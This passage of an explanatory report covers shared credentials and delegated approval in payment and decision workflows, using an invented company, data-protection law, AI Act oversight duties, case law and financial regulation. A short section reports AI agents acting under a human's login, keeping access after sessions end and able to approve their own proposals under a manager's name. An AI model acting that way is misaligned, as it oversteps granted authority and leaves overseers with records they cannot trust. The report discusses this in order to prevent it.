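# Shared Credentials and Delegated Approval in Automated Workflows

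## What an approval step is for and how a borrowed sign-off defeats it

An approval step pauses a workflow until an authorised person or program agrees to continue. Organisations require approval before paying suppliers, changing staff records, granting access to confidential files or releasing new software. In many of these workflows, a program now prepares the decision and a named person only has to approve it. The system records the approval as a sign-off, which shows who agreed and when. It identifies that person by a credential, which is whatever it accepts as proof of who someone is, such as a password, a token or a passkey (a cryptographic key that stays on a phone or computer). People lend each other credentials, and they pass approvals on to deputies, standing rules and software. The system can still record a sign-off in all these cases, even when the sign-off no longer serves its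 purpose.

Requiring approval before a transaction is a standard financial control. The 2025 edition of the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards* lists supervisory approval among the checks that can come before a payment. It also advises federal managers to consider preventive controls before those that detect errors after payment.

At an invented company, software proposes 2,000 supplier payments a month. Dana, a clerk, checks each proposal against the invoice. Omar, her manager, must then approve it before the bank transfers the money. Omar goes on leave for a month and gives Dana his login so that the suppliers still get paid.

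### The four jobs of an approval

Omar's approval normally gives every payment a second check. Dana may misread an amount or mistake a forged invoice for a genuine one, and Omar has a chance to catch the error. His approval also authorizes the payment. Dana may judge invoices as well as he does, but the company allows only certain people to commit its money, and she is not one of them. Approving a payment also makes Omar accountable for it. If the money goes to a fraudster, he will have to explain why he approved it, so he has a reason to look carefully. Finally, his approval leaves evidence for people who were not there, such as next year's auditor or a court.

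The second look and the limit on authority depend on separation of duties, the rule that no one person may both start and approve the same transaction. *Separation of Duty (SOD)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. GAO asks managers to consider a finer division, between the authority to approve, the custody of assets and the accounting. The rule guards against dishonesty as well as error. According to the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state security standard, a fraudulent user would have to collude with at least one other user. GAO concedes that two employees who act together can still get round the rule.

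Security specialists use the term non-repudiation for evidence strong enough that a signer cannot credibly deny having signed. One of the definitions in NIST's *non-repudiation* expressly covers the approval of information. IEEE's *Non-repudiation* also requires that a third party who was not present and trusts neither side be able to verify the evidence, so the auditor should not have to take Omar's or Dana's word for it.

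### Three failures

A borrowed sign-off is an approval recorded under the name of someone who did not make it. Dana produces 2,000 of them in the month that Omar is away, and the approval step fails at all four of its jobs. There is no second look, because the only reviewer has already passed the proposal. The company authorized Omar to approve payments, and lending a password does not transfer that authority. Nobody clearly answers for the result, since Omar never saw the payments and Dana's name is not on the approvals. The evidence is worse than none, because it shows Omar approving payments that Dana approved.

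Separation of duties fails here without setting off any alarm. NIST describes a two-person rule, under which any authorised user may take the first step and any *different* authorised user may take the second. Software that enforces the rule by comparing logins cannot detect one person using two accounts. Dana's account passed the proposal and Omar's account approved it, so the payment goes through. Dana could now pay a fictitious supplier while Omar is on leave, without needing him or anyone else as an accomplice.

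Lending the login also casts doubt on sign-offs that Omar did make. Non-repudiation protects against false denials, and if he denies having approved a payment during his leave, the denial is true. But once it is known that he lends out his login, he can just as easily disown a payment he approved himself the month before, and an auditor cannot tell the two cases apart from the log alone. If he had lent the login to a colleague with no part in preparing the payments, the company would have kept its second look but still lost the other three.

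Computer security distinguishes acting *as* someone, called impersonation, from acting *for* someone, called delegation of access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard by which programs swap one proof of access for another, defines both. Under impersonation, whoever receives a request cannot distinguish the party that sent it from the person whose rights it uses. Under delegation of access, the acting party keeps its own identity and openly represents the other. Dana impersonates Omar by using his password. An agent (software, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions for someone) also impersonates him if it runs under his account. If either had acted by delegation, the record could have named both the acting party and Omar.

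Omar could instead have openly delegated the decision itself. In a delegated approval, a deputy, a standing rule or a program decides in the first person's place. With a competent and properly authorised deputy, the approval still does all four jobs. Delegation fails when the deputy has no power to refuse or no means to judge. Suppose that Omar appoints a trainee, who sees a supplier's name and an amount but no invoice, and tells her never to hold up a payment. The record is accurate, since the trainee's own name is on each approval. But she cannot give the payment a meaningful second look without the invoice, and she exercises no authority because she cannot refuse. She is also named as answerable for a result she could not have changed. A standing rule such as "approve everything under €500" puts nobody's name on the approval, so responsibility falls back on whoever wrote the rule.

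This failure is easy to build into a workflow by accident, because "a human approves" sounds like a complete specification. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability in applications of large language models and found that the literature regularly invokes human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. Appointing the trainee settles only who reviews.

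In a nominal review, the right person signs off without examining the case. For example, Omar comes back from leave, selects every invoice in the queue and clicks "approve". He has the authority to approve them, he is accountable for the result, and his signature is genuine, but the company has lost its second check of the invoices. An auditor can tell from the record that Omar signed, but not that he read them. Records alone are therefore a poor way to detect nominal reviews, and finding them requires testing the reviewers.

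The distinction matters because the problems need different fixes. Giving Omar a login he couldn't share would stop Dana from signing as him, but it wouldn't address his Friday afternoons or help the trainee.

### What the second look is worth

Suppose that 20 of the invented company's 2,000 monthly proposals are wrong, and that each checker misses 20% of the wrong proposals they see. Dana catches 16 and lets 4 through. If Omar checks independently, he misses 20% of those 4, so an average of 0.8 wrong payments go out each month. If Dana signs for both of them, all 4 go out. Over a year, that is 48 wrong payments instead of about 10. In both cases, the record shows two reviewers for every payment.

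The figure of 4 is based on the assumption that Dana signs the second time without checking again. She might do better if she did check, depending on why she missed the error. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), written for analysts who estimate human error in nuclear power plants, separates slips from mistakes. After a slip, a person who understands the situation correctly is no more likely to err the next time, so on a second reading Dana may well notice a digit she skipped on the first. A mistake comes from a wrong understanding, which tends to persist. If she believed a fraudster's letter about a supplier's new bank account, she will probably still believe it when she signs under Omar's login.

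Nor do two separate people guarantee two independent checks. Omar knows that Dana is careful, and her tick is already on the screen when he opens the case. Whaley and Kelly expect dependence in much this situation, where a checker looks over the shoulder of someone whom he knows and trusts, and works without a form. Most real pairs will fall somewhere between full independence and Dana signing twice. A simple formula covers the whole range:

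P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1−p)

Here p is the share of wrong proposals that each checker misses alone, and r is the dependence between them, which ranges from 0, when they are independent, to 1, when Omar misses everything that Dana misses. The chance that Omar misses an error that Dana missed is r + (1−r)p, a weighted average of 1 and his ordinary miss rate. Multiplying that by p, the chance that Dana missed the error, gives the expression above. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, Omar misses 60% of the errors that reach him, together they miss 12%, and 2.4 of the 20 wrong payments go out.

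The weighted average comes from THERP, a method of predicting human error that appeared in a 1983 handbook for the nuclear industry and has five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combined its five equations into a single one. Applied to the invented company, the levels give these results:

| Level in THERP | r | Share of errors past Dana that Omar also misses | Wrong payments a month |
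|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Low | 0.05 | 24% | 1.0 |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 31% | 1.3 |
| High | 0.5 | 60% | 2.4 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 4.0 |

If Omar reviews payments independently, he prevents 3.2 wrong payments a month. This number falls linearly as r rises, to 1.6 at r = 0.5.

Nobody knows the right r for a payments office. Yang and Park point out that the THERP values never had a documented technical basis, although analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Their own estimates, from student operators on a nuclear simulator, ranged from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions in a pair, so the estimates apply poorly to a clerk and her manager. The 2.4 is best read as an illustration of how quickly the benefit of a second checker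 can shrink.

Guidance on what lowers r is better, at least qualitatively. Whaley and Kelly argue that new information breaks dependence if it changes how a person understands the situation. A different crew or a long interval may not be enough, because a whole organisation can share a mindset. They present much of this as new advice, not yet evaluated for use in the risk models of the time. Still, it fits the example well. Omar will probably catch more by phoning a supplier about its new bank account than by rereading the invoice that Dana has already read.

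### What automation adds

Automation speeds up the production of proposals but not the work of judging them. At two minutes each, 2,000 approvals take Omar about 67 hours a month. If the software starts to propose 20,000 payments and he has the same amount of time, he can give each one 12 seconds. Suppose that 1% of the proposals are still wrong, and that the company hires enough clerks to keep the first check as good as it was. Then 40 wrong proposals a month reach Omar. If he still misses one in five, he approves 8 of them, and if he gives up and approves everything without checking, all 40 go out. Giving up is tempting because only about one in 500 of the proposals that reach him is wrong.

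The volume may also stop depending on how many programs people set up. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal infrastructure for AI agents, observes that an agent can create further agents at machine speed, and more of them than any principal (the person it acts for) could review.

Lending a login to software removes some of the limits a human borrower has. Dana goes home in the evening and will only approve so many payments, but an agent with Omar's login can approve them at three in the morning. It can also carry on after Omar is back at his desk, unless someone changes the password or cuts off its access, and often nobody does. In a survey by Delinea, a security vendor, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their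 work is done* (2026).

Lending of this kind already seems to be common. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 31% of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity, and ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 68% could not clearly distinguish what agents did from what people did. Employees also lend credentials on their own initiative. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Fifth of UK Employees Share Passwords with AI* reports that 19% of the 1,000 UK workers polled by Dashlane, which sells credential security, had shared a password, key or login with an AI tool. One in ten let AI process payments, according to TechRadar's *'The risks of AI spread faster'*.

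Security vendors ran or commissioned all three surveys and have an interest in alarming results. None of the figures measures borrowed sign-offs, because a login that an agent uses may carry no right to approve anything. If it does, the agent that proposes a payment may also be able to approve it, and the approval will appear under a manager's name. Vivek Vuppala, who builds enterprise AI products, says in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* that "the record means nothing" if the agent can click its own approve button.

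## Deciding who must sign and who may stand in

Before Omar goes on leave, his company needs to know whether anyone else may approve payments, and on what terms. Six questions settle this for any decision in a workflow:

1. Does a law require a person to take part?
2. Must it be a particular person?
3. May that person delegate the decision?
4. To whom?
5. Within what limits?
6. Until when?

The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make the rest unnecessary. If a statute reserves a decision for one official and forbids delegation, no deputy can sign, and the workflow has to wait until that official is back. If no law requires a person to sign, a company can still require it, as Omar's does for payments. The company then answers the remaining questions from its own rules.

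Suppose the software at Omar's company proposes payments and also proposes suspending suppliers it flags for suspected fraud. Some of these suppliers are sole traders who depend on the company's orders for their income. The law treats suspending a supplier very differently from making a payment.

### Decisions about people in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of personal data if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's behaviour, finances or other traits. A company may still automate the decision when a contract with the person makes it necessary, when EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented.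 Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result.

Paying an invoice will rarely fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the regulation protects individuals rather than companies, and a supplier who receives the agreed amount has lost nothing. Suspending a sole trader probably does, since the trader is an individual and may lose most of their income.

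Putting a person at the end of the process may not be enough for the company to avoid Article 22. The Court of Justice of the EU considered a similar arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

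The judges relied on the referring German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. They also worried that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant could then question only the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judgment concerned two separate organisations, but the reasoning also fits a single company in which a clerk suspends every trader that the software flags. The Court set no threshold for how much agreement is too much. A high rate of agreement proves little by itself. Only about one in 500 of the payment proposals that reach Omar is wrong, so he would agree with nearly all of them even if he read every invoice. Whether he looks at the case and could refuse is better evidence.

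The EU's data-protection authorities had already taken this position in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. They expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automated profiles without any real influence on the result, the authorities still regard the decision as solely automated.

A recent fine involved a case that closely resembles the sole traders'. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, Uber closed the accounts permanently. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between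 2018 and 2022. The fine is almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed, and no court has yet made a final ruling. Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, reports that Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says people now take part in such decisions.

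The law firm Mills & Reeve concludes that a human must remain available to step in when someone thinks automation has treated them unfairly. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception does need such a person. But handling complaints after a suspension has taken effect does not make the original decision a human one. For that, the company needs a person to approve the suspension before it takes effect.

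### Meaningful involvement in UK law

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new articles apply to decisions from 5 February 2026 onwards.

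A UK company may therefore automate the suspension of a sole trader more freely than an EU company may. It must still inform the trader, hear their side, let them contest the decision and provide human intervention if they ask for it. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. These rules do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved from the start, which gives companies a reason to overstate the human role in their approval steps.

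Parliament left "meaningful" largely undefined. Anyone applying it must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and the Secretary of State may make regulations about which cases count. The same Act sets a much easier test for the intelligence services, exempting their decisions from the rules on automation if the process includes an *opportunity* for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision. Omar would pass that test when he selects the whole queue and clicks "approve", because he had the opportunity to do otherwise. An unused opportunity is unlikely to be enough under Article 22A.

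The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, gives the term more content in draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), the human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
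- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wrote these criteria for significant decisions about people, but they also work as a checklist for payments. The trainee deputy from the earlier example fails on influence, authority and data. Omar has the influence, authority and training he needs, but he fails on review and data when he approves the whole queue with one click.

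The ICO wants the reviewer to meet the criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. The review must also come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of what the human did. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement in its later decisions. In the ICO's example of an adequate arrangement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

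Some automatic outcomes are still human decisions. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, its system applies that choice without evaluating anyone, and the ICO attributes the decision to the person who made the rule. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform that accepts or rejects applicants by analysing their rental history, landlord ratings and behaviour. By the same reasoning, "approve every invoice under €500" is a human decision made in advance. "Suspend every trader with a fraud score above 80" is different because the software has to evaluate the trader before it can apply the rule.

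This guidance is not yet final. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and final guidance was due in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The previous guidance stays in place until the new guidance is final, as the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, should follow, but not before 2027.

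However, the final text is unlikely to allow rubber-stamping. The ICO points out that it already required active involvement under the old Article 22. Its draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Oversight of high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A program that proposes supplier payments is unlikely to be one of them. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily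 on a machine's output. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

All this ensures that a person can intervene, but Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect. Whether a person must sign usually depends on data-protection law or sector-specific rules.

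Article 14(5) is the exception. It concerns remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" is important here. If each verifier misses errors as often as Dana and Omar do, two independent verifiers would both accept 4% of false matches. If the second tends to follow the first (a dependence of 0.5), they would both accept 12%. An interface that shows the second verifier the first one's answer could therefore triple the number of false matches they accept. A recital in the Act's preamble allows the system's operator to be one of the two verifiers and the system's automatic logs to serve as a record of both verifications.

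The two-person requirement does not cover systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with their own passport. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, it also does not apply where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, but a police force cannot waive it without such a law.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including remote biometric identification. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

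### When a statute names the official

Statutes often give a decision to the holder of a particular office, which raises the second and third questions together. The answers come from public law, which binds public bodies but not companies like Omar's. But courts have spent decades working out the difference between signing a decision and making it, and several of their distinctions carry over to an approval step.

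In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), businesses that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum rates the Secretary of Agriculture had set for them. They claimed that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence or their arguments, and had only consulted his staff. The Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if this were true, because "the one who decides must hear." The Court allowed an examiner to take the evidence and competent subordinates to sift and analyse it, provided the Secretary then considered it and reached his own conclusion.

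By analogy, Omar may let software match invoices to orders and summarize the results for him. He would still have to look at enough of the underlying material to form his own judgement, and the summary would have to point him to that material.

The same dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, after a lower court had allowed the businesses to question the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The justices disapproved, reasoning that courts do not question judges about how they reached a verdict and that officials deserve the same respect. In 1971 the Court added that where an official had made formal findings, such questioning would require a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Officials must still consider the evidence, but outsiders can seldom find out whether they did. An employer can check more easily because it can test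 its own reviewers.

British courts are less strict about who considers the matter. During the Second World War, a senior official requisitioned a factory on behalf of the Commissioners of Works, who held the legal power to do so. The owners objected. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal held that ministers have far too many functions to attend to each personally, so Parliament must expect responsible officials to act in their name. Legally, the official's decision is the minister's. The safeguard is political, because the minister answers to Parliament for the decision and for choosing someone suitable to make it.

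*Carltona* does not excuse Dana's use of Omar's login, because it does not justify hiding who acted. An official can sign "for the minister" under their own name, so that the record shows both. The principle also depends on a minister's accountability to Parliament, and a payments office has no equivalent.

The UK Supreme Court found a limit to the principle in *R v Adams* (2020). In 1973 the British government detained Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial in Northern Ireland, and courts later convicted him twice for trying to escape. The detention order required the Secretary of State to consider the case, but a junior minister had done so instead. The legislation covered making an order and signing it in separate paragraphs. It allowed junior ministers to sign, but the paragraph on making the order named only the Secretary of State. The Court concluded that he had to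 decide personally, given this wording, the seriousness of detention without trial, and the lack of evidence that considering these cases would have overburdened him. Adams had therefore never been in lawful custody, and the Court quashed both convictions about 45 years after the trials.

*Adams* shows that a rule listing who may *sign* does not necessarily determine who may *decide*, so workflow designers should check which verb a rule uses. A workflow that stores only an "approver" field does not distinguish the two roles.

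In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered whether a computer-generated letter expressed a decision. A tax official had entered details into a template system, which produced a letter that appeared to let Pintarich settle his tax debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000. He paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it outwardly. Nobody had concluded that the interest should be waived, so the letter did not express a decision.

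The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought that the law should adapt to automated systems making many official decisions, and that people should be able to rely on what these systems send them. His worry is serious because, under the majority's approach, an agency that automates its letters without proper review can disown the ones it regrets, harming whoever acted on them. The safest course is for a legislature to address the point directly, as the UK's Social Security Act 1998 does by allowing a computer to make certain decisions for the Secretary of State if an officer is responsible for its operation.

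### Managers who delegate in financial firms

A private company can usually delegate as far as its own rules and its agreement with the bank allow. UK financial firms have less freedom because a conduct rule of their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to delegate their responsibilities only to an appropriate person and to oversee the delegated work effectively. Under the FCA's guidance, it is a failing for a manager to disregard an issue after delegating it or to accept an implausible explanation without testing it.

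If Omar held such a post at a bank, he would keep some responsibility for the work after appointing a deputy. He would need reason to believe the deputy was competent and a way to supervise the work while he was away. Who bears the loss when something goes wrong is a separate question.

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI, which create no new requirements, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Senior managers must understand a model well enough to oversee and challenge its use in their area, but they need not master every technical detail. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA also lists meaningful human oversight, as opposed to box-ticking, as good practice. Some firms had introduced AI tools before they settled who was in charge, and when problems appeared, staff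 had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) lists clearly defined escalation triggers among the features the FCA found in firms that use AI responsibly. For an approval step, this suggests deciding in advance which cases the approver should escalate. A deputy who is unsure about a payment should be able to refer it to someone else instead of having to approve or reject it.

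According to Mondaq, the FCA also believes that a person in the loop reduces risk, but that a firm which depends on people to prevent bad outcomes should consider changing the model or how it uses the model. If Omar rejects the same kind of duplicate invoice every week, the company should repair the software that keeps proposing it, which would also make his absence easier to cover.

These rules already matter in practice. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 financial firms that completed the full Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed agents. Most of these agents supported decisions that humans make and execute. The result describes only the firms that replied, not the whole sector. The FCA plans a framework for agents in finance that will cover delegated authority, but it has not yet published detailed standards. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic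 AI expectations for UK firms* says that firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they build an AI system or buy it.

### What each stand-in preserves

Where the law permits delegation, a company can replace Omar's individual attention in several ways. It can appoint a deputy, let one sign-off cover many cases, write a rule that approves some cases automatically, or have another program do the review. They differ in how much of the original approval they keep:

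| Stand-in | Second look | Authority | Accountability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named deputy | Yes, given the documents and the time | Yes, within the delegation | Deputy, and whoever appointed the deputy | Names the deputy and the absent approver |
| Batch approval | Only for the cases the approver opens | Yes | Approver | Shows agreement to the batch, not a review of each case |
| Standing rule | No | Yes, within the rule's limits | The rule's owner, if it has one | Shows which rule applied, if the system stores each version |
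| Automated reviewer | In part | Only what a person granted beforehand | The people who put it in place | Shows what the program checked |

A named deputy is the only stand-in who can do all four jobs of an approval. This option also takes the most staff time, because the deputy needs the same 67 hours a month as Omar, about 40% of a full-time job. If the company appoints a deputy without reducing her other work, it should expect her reviews to be nominal.

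Batch approval saves time by giving up most of the second look. Suppose that Omar signs for all 2,000 payments together after opening 100 of them at random. Four of the 2,000 are wrong, and he recognises a wrong payment 80% of the time. The chance that he finds at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.002 × 0.8)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 15%

On average, 3.84 of the 4 wrong payments still go out, compared with 0.8 if he checked each one. Random sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how often errors occur, but it stops few of them. Omar would do better to open the payments most likely to be wrong, such as those to a new bank account. Batches also suit cases that are alike. If 60 landlords receive the same rent as last month in the same accounts, he can learn most of what he needs to know from a screen that confirms this. For significant decisions about people, a batch that he only samples would fail the ICO's criteria.

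A standing rule goes further, since nobody looks at the individual case before it takes effect. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, sets out five levels of autonomy. At one level, according to Mondaq's summary, *The Mills Review*, a human "approver" signs off on key steps while the AI acts. At another, a human "observer" monitors while the AI executes. A standing rule moves Omar from approver to observer for every payment it covers.

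This can be worthwhile. Suppose that 1,200 of the 2,000 payments are for less than €500, with an average of €200, and that errors are equally common among large and small payments. A rule that approves the small ones saves Omar 40 hours a month. Of the 4 errors that get past Dana, 2.4 will be in small payments, and Omar would have caught 1.9 of those. Without his check, the company therefore loses about €380 a month, which is probably less than 40 hours of his time would cost.

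The calculation holds only if nobody exploits the rule. A dishonest supplier who learns of the limit can split a false invoice for €4,900 into ten for €490, and all ten will pass. A second limit, such as €1,000 per supplier per month, would stop the third invoice. Amount is also a poor measure of some risks. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO, in a call for evidence on AI agents, expects approval thresholds to be proportionate to the risk of what an agent can do with personal data. The same principle applies to payments. A person should approve the first transfer to a changed bank account, even if it is for €30, because later, larger payments will go to the same account.

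The rule also needs a named owner, who should set a date to review it, because a limit that works for 1,200 small payments a month may not work for 12,000.

An automated reviewer can apply the same checks to every case, but it cannot be held accountable for the outcome. A person with the necessary authority therefore has to decide what it may approve and take responsibility for that choice.

### A delegation entry for Omar's leave

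No law requires a particular person to approve ordinary supplier payments at Omar's company, and its rules let the finance director appoint a deputy. She chooses Lena, who manages payroll. Lena knows how to read an invoice, holds a position equal to Omar's and has no part in ordering goods or preparing supplier payments. The finance director enters the following in the approval system:

| Field | Entry |
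|---|---|
| Absent approver | Omar, payments manager |
| Deputy | Lena, payroll manager, using her own login |
| Appointed by | Finance director |
| Scope | Approve, reject or escalate supplier payments that a clerk has checked. No changes to bank details and no suspensions of suppliers |
| Amount limit | €10,000 per payment and €25,000 per supplier during the period. The finance director decides anything above |
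| Valid | From 1 July, 00:00, to 31 July, 23:59, or until Omar resumes, if earlier. The system then removes the right automatically |
| Onward delegation | None, whether to a colleague, a rule or a program |
| Excluded persons | Nobody may approve a payment that they requested, entered or checked. Dana and the other clerks may not act as deputy |
| Documents | Invoice, order, delivery note and the date of the last change to the supplier's bank details |
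| If Lena is absent | The finance director approves, or the payment waits |

The scope leaves out bank details because Lena could otherwise redirect a supplier's payments and approve them herself. She could then commit fraud alone, and the €25,000 cap would apply separately to each supplier she chose.

The system has to apply the exclusions to people, not just accounts, because Dana may also have an administrator account. It must catch Lena's own expenses too, since payroll managers sometimes submit invoices.

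The ban on onward delegation follows an old legal presumption that someone who holds a delegated power may not pass it on without permission. It also has a practical purpose, because the finance director has judged only Lena's competence and independence. Without the ban, if Lena fell ill in the second week, she could hand the queue to Dana, the colleague who knows it best.

If a deputy's right to approve expires automatically, nobody has to remember to revoke it. A right that outlasts the absence gives the company two approvers where it planned for one, and a clerk with a doubtful invoice can then choose the more lenient. The early end date has the same purpose. If Omar comes back on 20 July, he and his deputy should not both be approving invoices for the rest of the month.

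If the company adopts the €500 rule, 800 payments will still go to Lena and take her about 27 hours. The finance director should relieve her of that much payroll work before July and name someone to own the rule while Omar is away. The director should also look at Lena's rejections and escalations each week, as a senior manager at a bank would be expected to do under the FCA's conduct rule. With so few errors in the queue, a week without any would be normal, but if Lena asks no questions in a whole month of unfamiliar suppliers, the director should talk to her about it.

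Suspensions need their own entry. An amount limit makes little sense for them because a small contract may be a sole trader's entire income. Whoever stands in must see the evidence that led the software to flag the trader, understand how it calculated the score, and be free to reject the proposed suspension before the trader loses any work. In July, the finance director keeps these decisions for herself. If she is away too, the proposed suspension waits. Meanwhile, the company can hold back a disputed payment for a few days if a person has reviewed the case and the contract with the trader allows it.

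## Finding out why people share credentials and removing the reasons

Lena's appointment gives Omar's company a proper way to pay its suppliers in July, but people may not use it. Appointing a deputy takes the finance director at least an afternoon, while Omar can give Dana his password in ten seconds, so people in a hurry will be tempted to share passwords instead. To prevent borrowed sign-offs, the company has to find out where people share logins and what they gain by it.

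### Looking for shared logins

Logs are the easiest place to start. If the company compares its sign-offs with the leave calendar, Dana's 2,000 approvals stand out because Omar was away when the system recorded them. The company can also look for accounts active in two places at once, or for payments checked and approved on the same computer under two names within seconds of each other.

Some of these matches will be innocent. Omar may have left his office computer logged in while he worked on a laptop, or he may have approved a payment at Dana's desk after asking her about it. Sharing that looks normal also won't stand out in the logs. If Dana uses Omar's unlocked computer while he is at lunch, the account, device and time all look right. AI tools make tracing harder. In the Delinea survey, according to Help Net Security, only 36% of IT respondents could always trace an AI tool's access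 to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it.

Interviews are better for finding reasons, but people may deny breaking a rule, especially to a manager. An interviewer will probably learn more by asking about the work ("What happens to an urgent payment when Omar is in a meeting?") than by asking about passwords. Help-desk staff are also worth interviewing because they hear about other people's problems.

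An anonymous survey reaches more people, although in a department of six, the answers may give the respondents away. A method called randomised response offers more protection. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the company can still estimate how common sharing is:

share who have lent a login = 2 × (share who answer "yes") − 1

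If 65% answer "yes", about 30% have lent a login. The coin adds a lot of noise, so the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 400 answers and about 30 points with 40 answers. The method therefore only suits large organisations.

### Two studies of hospital staff

The best-known figure on credential sharing comes from a survey of medical staff that ran from January 2014 to January 2015. Hassidim, Korach and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (2017), asked respondents whether anyone had ever shared credentials with them. They didn't ask whether respondents had shared their own, because that question might suggest guilt and discourage honest answers. They emailed the four-question Hebrew form to people they worked with and posted it in Facebook groups for medical workers.

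About 2,500 people saw the survey and 299 answered it. Of these, 220 (73.6%) said a colleague had given them credentials. Among the 171 who estimated how often this had happened, the average was 4.75 times. All 45 residents (doctors training in a specialty) had received a colleague's credentials, compared with 57.5% of the 66 nurses.

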